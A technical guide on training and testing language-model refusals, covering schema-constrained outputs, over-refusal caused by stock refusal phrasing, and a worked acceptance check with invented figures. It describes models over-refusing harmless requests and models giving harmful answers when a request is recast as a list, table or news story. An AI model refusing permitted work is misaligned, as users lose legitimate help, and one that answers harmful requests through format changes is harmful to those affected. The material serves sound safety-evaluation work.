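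According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent guide for Claude, the refusal message takes precedence over the schema. The response then has the stop reason "refusal" but still has the status code for a successful call. A program that checks only for error codes will miss the refusal and may fail when it tries to read the text as structured data.

According to Anthropic's guide, the schema restricts Claude's final answer but not its thinking, so a model that reasons first can decide to refuse before the structure applies. The service also adds a system prompt that describes the expected format. Because a schema changes both the model's input and its permitted output, a refusal test in ordinary chat does not cover the structured mode.

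Some harmless inputs do not fit the schema. OpenAI warns that a model will still try to fill in the fields and may invent content, and suggests telling the model to return empty fields or a fixed sentence instead. Evaluators should be careful with empty fields, because an empty list could mean that the model declined or that it found nothing to report.

Developers who run an open model with their own schema software have to add a way for the model to refuse. One way is to make the first field a choice between "answered" and "declined", followed by a reason and then a list that may be empty. The model writes the fields in order, so if the list came first, it would write the harmful content before reaching the choice. An explicit option to refuse helped several of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, but others may not use it reliably, so developers should run the same harmful requests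 with and without the schema.

### How stock refusals cause over-refusal

A model that refuses everything will pass any test made up of harmful requests, so over-refusal has to be measured separately. The wording of the training refusals has a large effect on over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and the reason that follows. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the responses to the harmful requests. They tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look harmful, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon.

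| Training refusals for Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests answered (two test sets) | Harmless requests answered (two test sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement, then reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Neutral fixed phrase, then reason | 2%, 4% | 44%, 46% |
| 15 different statements, then reason | 2%, 2% | 55%, 55% |
| Reason, then statement | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

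Removing the statement made the model answer far more harmless requests, but also made it slightly less safe on one test set. On four harder sets of harmful requests, the average harmful-answer rate was 20 percent with reasons alone and 21 percent with statements and reasons. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

The neutral phrase, "Thank you for asking!", did nearly as much damage as a refusal statement, so the problem is partly that all the refusals begin alike. Kim and Kim argue that when a fixed opening follows every harmful request, the model learns to produce it in response to superficial cues such as the word "shoot". As evidence, they removed words from harmless requests and measured how each model's first-token probabilities changed. In most cases, the model trained on statements and reasons reacted most to risky or meaningless words, while the model trained on reasons alone reacted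 to words that carried the meaning.

Training on reasons alone might also help with format inflation, since a refusal without a stock opening does not depend on one phrase being the most likely way to begin, but Kim and Kim did not test requests for particular formats. Keyword scoring would be unsuitable for such a test because it would count a refusal such as "It is highly illegal and dangerous" as a harmful answer.

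### Whether matched refusals could teach a model to refuse lists

SafeStyle attaches refusals to requests with the same format words, so a model might learn to treat the words themselves as a cue for refusing. Another experiment by Kim and Kim shows how this could happen. They chose five risky words and trained one model for each, using refusal statements only for harmful requests that contained the model's word and reasons alone for other harmful requests. All five models answered fewer harmless requests containing their own word than a model trained on reasons alone, with drops of 6 to 24 percentage points. However, there were only 50 harmless requests per word, so the smallest drop was three requests, and for "money" the rate also fell by 18 points in the four models trained on other words.

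By the earlier formula for the odds of harm, a model could learn to refuse harmless list requests if lists made up a larger share of the harmful training requests than of the harmless ones. In the main SafeStyle experiments, all harmful and harmless requests have the same format, so the ratio of the two shares is 1 and the format gives no reason to refuse. As an invented contrast, suppose a developer adds 50 refusals of list requests to a general dataset that has no other refusals and in which 5 percent of the harmless requests ask for lists. The ratio is then 1 / 0.05, or 20. If a harmless request looks slightly suspicious, with odds of harm of 1 to 20, asking for a list would raise those odds to 1 to 1.

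The refusals should therefore have about the same mix of formats as the harmless examples. SafeStyle approximates this in mixed datasets by sampling common format words. Xiao and colleagues found that their models still answered ordinary harmless requests well in the trained format, so the models did not learn to refuse every request for a list. However, their tests of usefulness did not focus on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where over-refusal is most likely, so it is still unclear whether the models refuse too many of those.

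Harmless training examples that share cues with harmful requests offer some protection. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the cues from a set of harmful training requests and writes harmless requests that contain them. Words such as "inject" and "drop" may look risky, for example, but are ordinary in database work. In one of its experiments with a Llama 2 model, the model still refused many harmless requests when trained with general instruction data. Training with the matched data led to far fewer of these refusals and also improved safety. A developer training a model to refuse harmful list requests could include harmless ones, such as "Create a list of ways to kill weeds", with helpful answers.

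Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained a Llama 3.1 model on 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals. The model gave unsafe answers to 4.4 percent of harmful requests and refused 27.7 percent of difficult harmless ones. With 2,400 examples drawn at random from one of the safety datasets they compared, the figures were 2.3 and 52.1 percent. The combined data therefore led to slightly more unsafe answers but far fewer refusals of harmless requests. Training on it took about one hour on a single graphics processor. A mixed dataset with 262,000 examples took 289 hours and gave worse results on both measures, so training time is not a reason to leave out the harmless requests.

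### An acceptance check

A developer should judge a repair by how the model behaves on requests and formats that the training did not include, because the choice of training method does not show whether the repair worked. Nguyen and colleagues compared three training methods, and none produced refusal that was spread across many components of the model, preserved general ability, and could be corrected with small edits.

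Suppose a developer repairs a model by training it to refuse harmful plain requests, list requests and requests for legal documents, with matching harmless examples. The developer keeps two other formats, tables and news stories, out of the training data. The test uses 400 harmful subjects and 400 harmless ones that look harmful, all absent from the training set. The developer writes a request about each subject in all five formats and gives every request to the model before and after the repair. One full run produces 8,000 answers, and several runs would give steadier rates.

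Before looking at any results, the developer writes down three conditions that the repaired model must meet in every format:

- The 95 percent confidence interval for the harmful-answer rate lies entirely below 10 percent.
- The 95 percent interval for the rise in refusals of harmless requests lies entirely below 5 points.
- At least 95 percent of the answers to harmless requests have the requested format.

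The last condition catches a model that has become safe by ignoring requests for lists. Fixing the numbers in advance keeps the developer from choosing limits that the repair happens to meet. Here are the invented results for the first two conditions, with the third met throughout:

| Invented results | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request (trained) | 4% → 3% | 6% → 7% | Pass |
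| List (trained) | 19% → 4% | 5% → 7% | Pass |
| Legal document (trained) | 23% → 5% | 7% → 9% | Pass |
| Table (held out) | 17% → 5% | 5% → 7% | Pass |
| News story (held out) | 21% → 16% | 6% → 7% | Fail |

With 400 subjects, a measured rate of 5 percent has an interval of about 3.3 to 7.6 percent, which meets the first condition. The interval for news stories is 12.7 to 19.9 percent, so even its lower end is too high. For harmless requests, the largest rise is 2 points. If 6 percent of the paired outcomes changed, the interval for that rise is −0.4 to 4.4 points, which is just inside the limit.

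The repair reduced format inflation from 15 points to 1 for lists, which were in the training data, but only from 17 points to 13 for news stories, which were held out. The model has therefore learned to refuse in particular formats more than to refuse the harmful subjects themselves. The mean harmful-answer rate over the five formats is 6.6 percent, so reporting only the average would have hidden this failure. Holding out only tables would have hidden it too, because tables are similar to lists. The held-out formats should include at least one that differs greatly from anything in the training data.

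A repair has to pass in every format, so testing more formats makes a good repair more likely to fail by chance, without making it easier for a bad one to pass. A developer can reduce that risk by using more subjects, but should not rerun a failed format until it passes.

The developer's obvious response to the failure is to add refusals of requests for news stories, along with harmless examples. News stories then become a trained format, so the next check needs a new held-out format and new subjects. If each new format fails, adding formats one at a time is not solving the problem, and the developer could try refusals in a much wider range of formats, or recovery examples, which do not depend on the model opening with a refusal.

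A model from a single training run may also pass the check by chance, because results vary with the random seed. If resources allow, the developer should train two or three copies with different seeds and check each one. The developer should also repeat the check after any later fine-tuning, even on harmless data.
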